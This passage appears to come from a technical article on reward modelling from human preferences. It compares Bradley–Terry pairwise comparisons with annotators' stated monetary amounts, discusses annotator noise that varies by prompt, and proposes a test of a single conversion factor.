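The pattern fits the theory, because the amounts shifted effort from style to improvements that annotators valued more. But both methods ranked pairs barely better than chance, and the results depended heavily on the penalty weight β. At β = 0.01 the two methods ranked 50% and 65% of pairs correctly, and at β = 0.25 both ranked only 34% correctly. These results are weak evidence that amounts given by humans improve a well-tuned model.

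### The reply from Bradley–Terry

The impossibility proof assumes that annotators never make mistakes, so their choices show which answer is better but not by how much. If their choices instead followed the Bradley–Terry model, the two developers' data would differ. The first developer's annotators would almost always prefer A's medical answer because its gain is 10, while the second's would prefer it only 73% of the time. With enough comparisons, an algorithm could recover both gaps and choose the right model for each developer.

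Whitfill and Slocum answer that the frequency with which people prefer one answer to another measures how obvious an improvement is, not how much it matters. Nearly everyone prefers a text without a glaring spelling mistake, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Both preference rates are close to 100%, but the second improvement is far more important. They add that most datasets contain only one comparison of any two answers, which is too few to estimate a frequency. This objection is weaker, because a reward model can pool data from similar pairs.

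Pooling across prompts also requires assuming that annotators are equally noisy on every prompt. Suppose 73% prefer A's medical answer and 88% prefer B's greeting. The Bradley–Terry gaps are 1 and 2, so B is better overall. But if judging medical answers is three times as noisy, the same 73% corresponds to a gap of 3, and A is better. We can't tell from the frequencies which is true, so the impossibility result applies again once noise may vary by prompt. The logistic formula is also an assumption. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it from a more general model of uncertain rewards, but only under specific conditions on their distribution.

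The case for stated amounts has its own assumptions. A dollar must be worth the same to an annotator whether it buys a better diagnosis or a better poem, and hypothetical payments must reflect real values. Rescaling every annotator's amounts to the same spread assumes that annotators care equally strongly on average. The developer must also accept the annotators' valuations as the right ones for the product.

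Whitfill and Slocum offer two pieces of evidence that Bradley–Terry is wrong. First, the stated amounts have a more peaked distribution than a logistic one, with thinner tails. This does not test the model, which makes the noise in judging a single pair logistic but allows the gaps between different pairs to have any distribution. Second, and more relevant, gaps learned from the amounts predicted new amounts on held-out pairs with 56% lower squared error than gaps learned from comparisons. Some of this advantage arises because only the method that learned from amounts was trained to predict them.

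A fairer test would collect many comparisons and several stated amounts for the same pairs, then check whether one conversion factor between log-odds and amounts fits every kind of prompt. If the factor varies between kinds of prompt but is stable within each, a developer could still rely mainly on comparisons and repeat only the last step of CLR for each kind, using numerical judgements of the gaps to set the scale. If the noise in one judgement is about as large as a typical gap, 100 judgements would be enough to estimate the factor to within about 10%.
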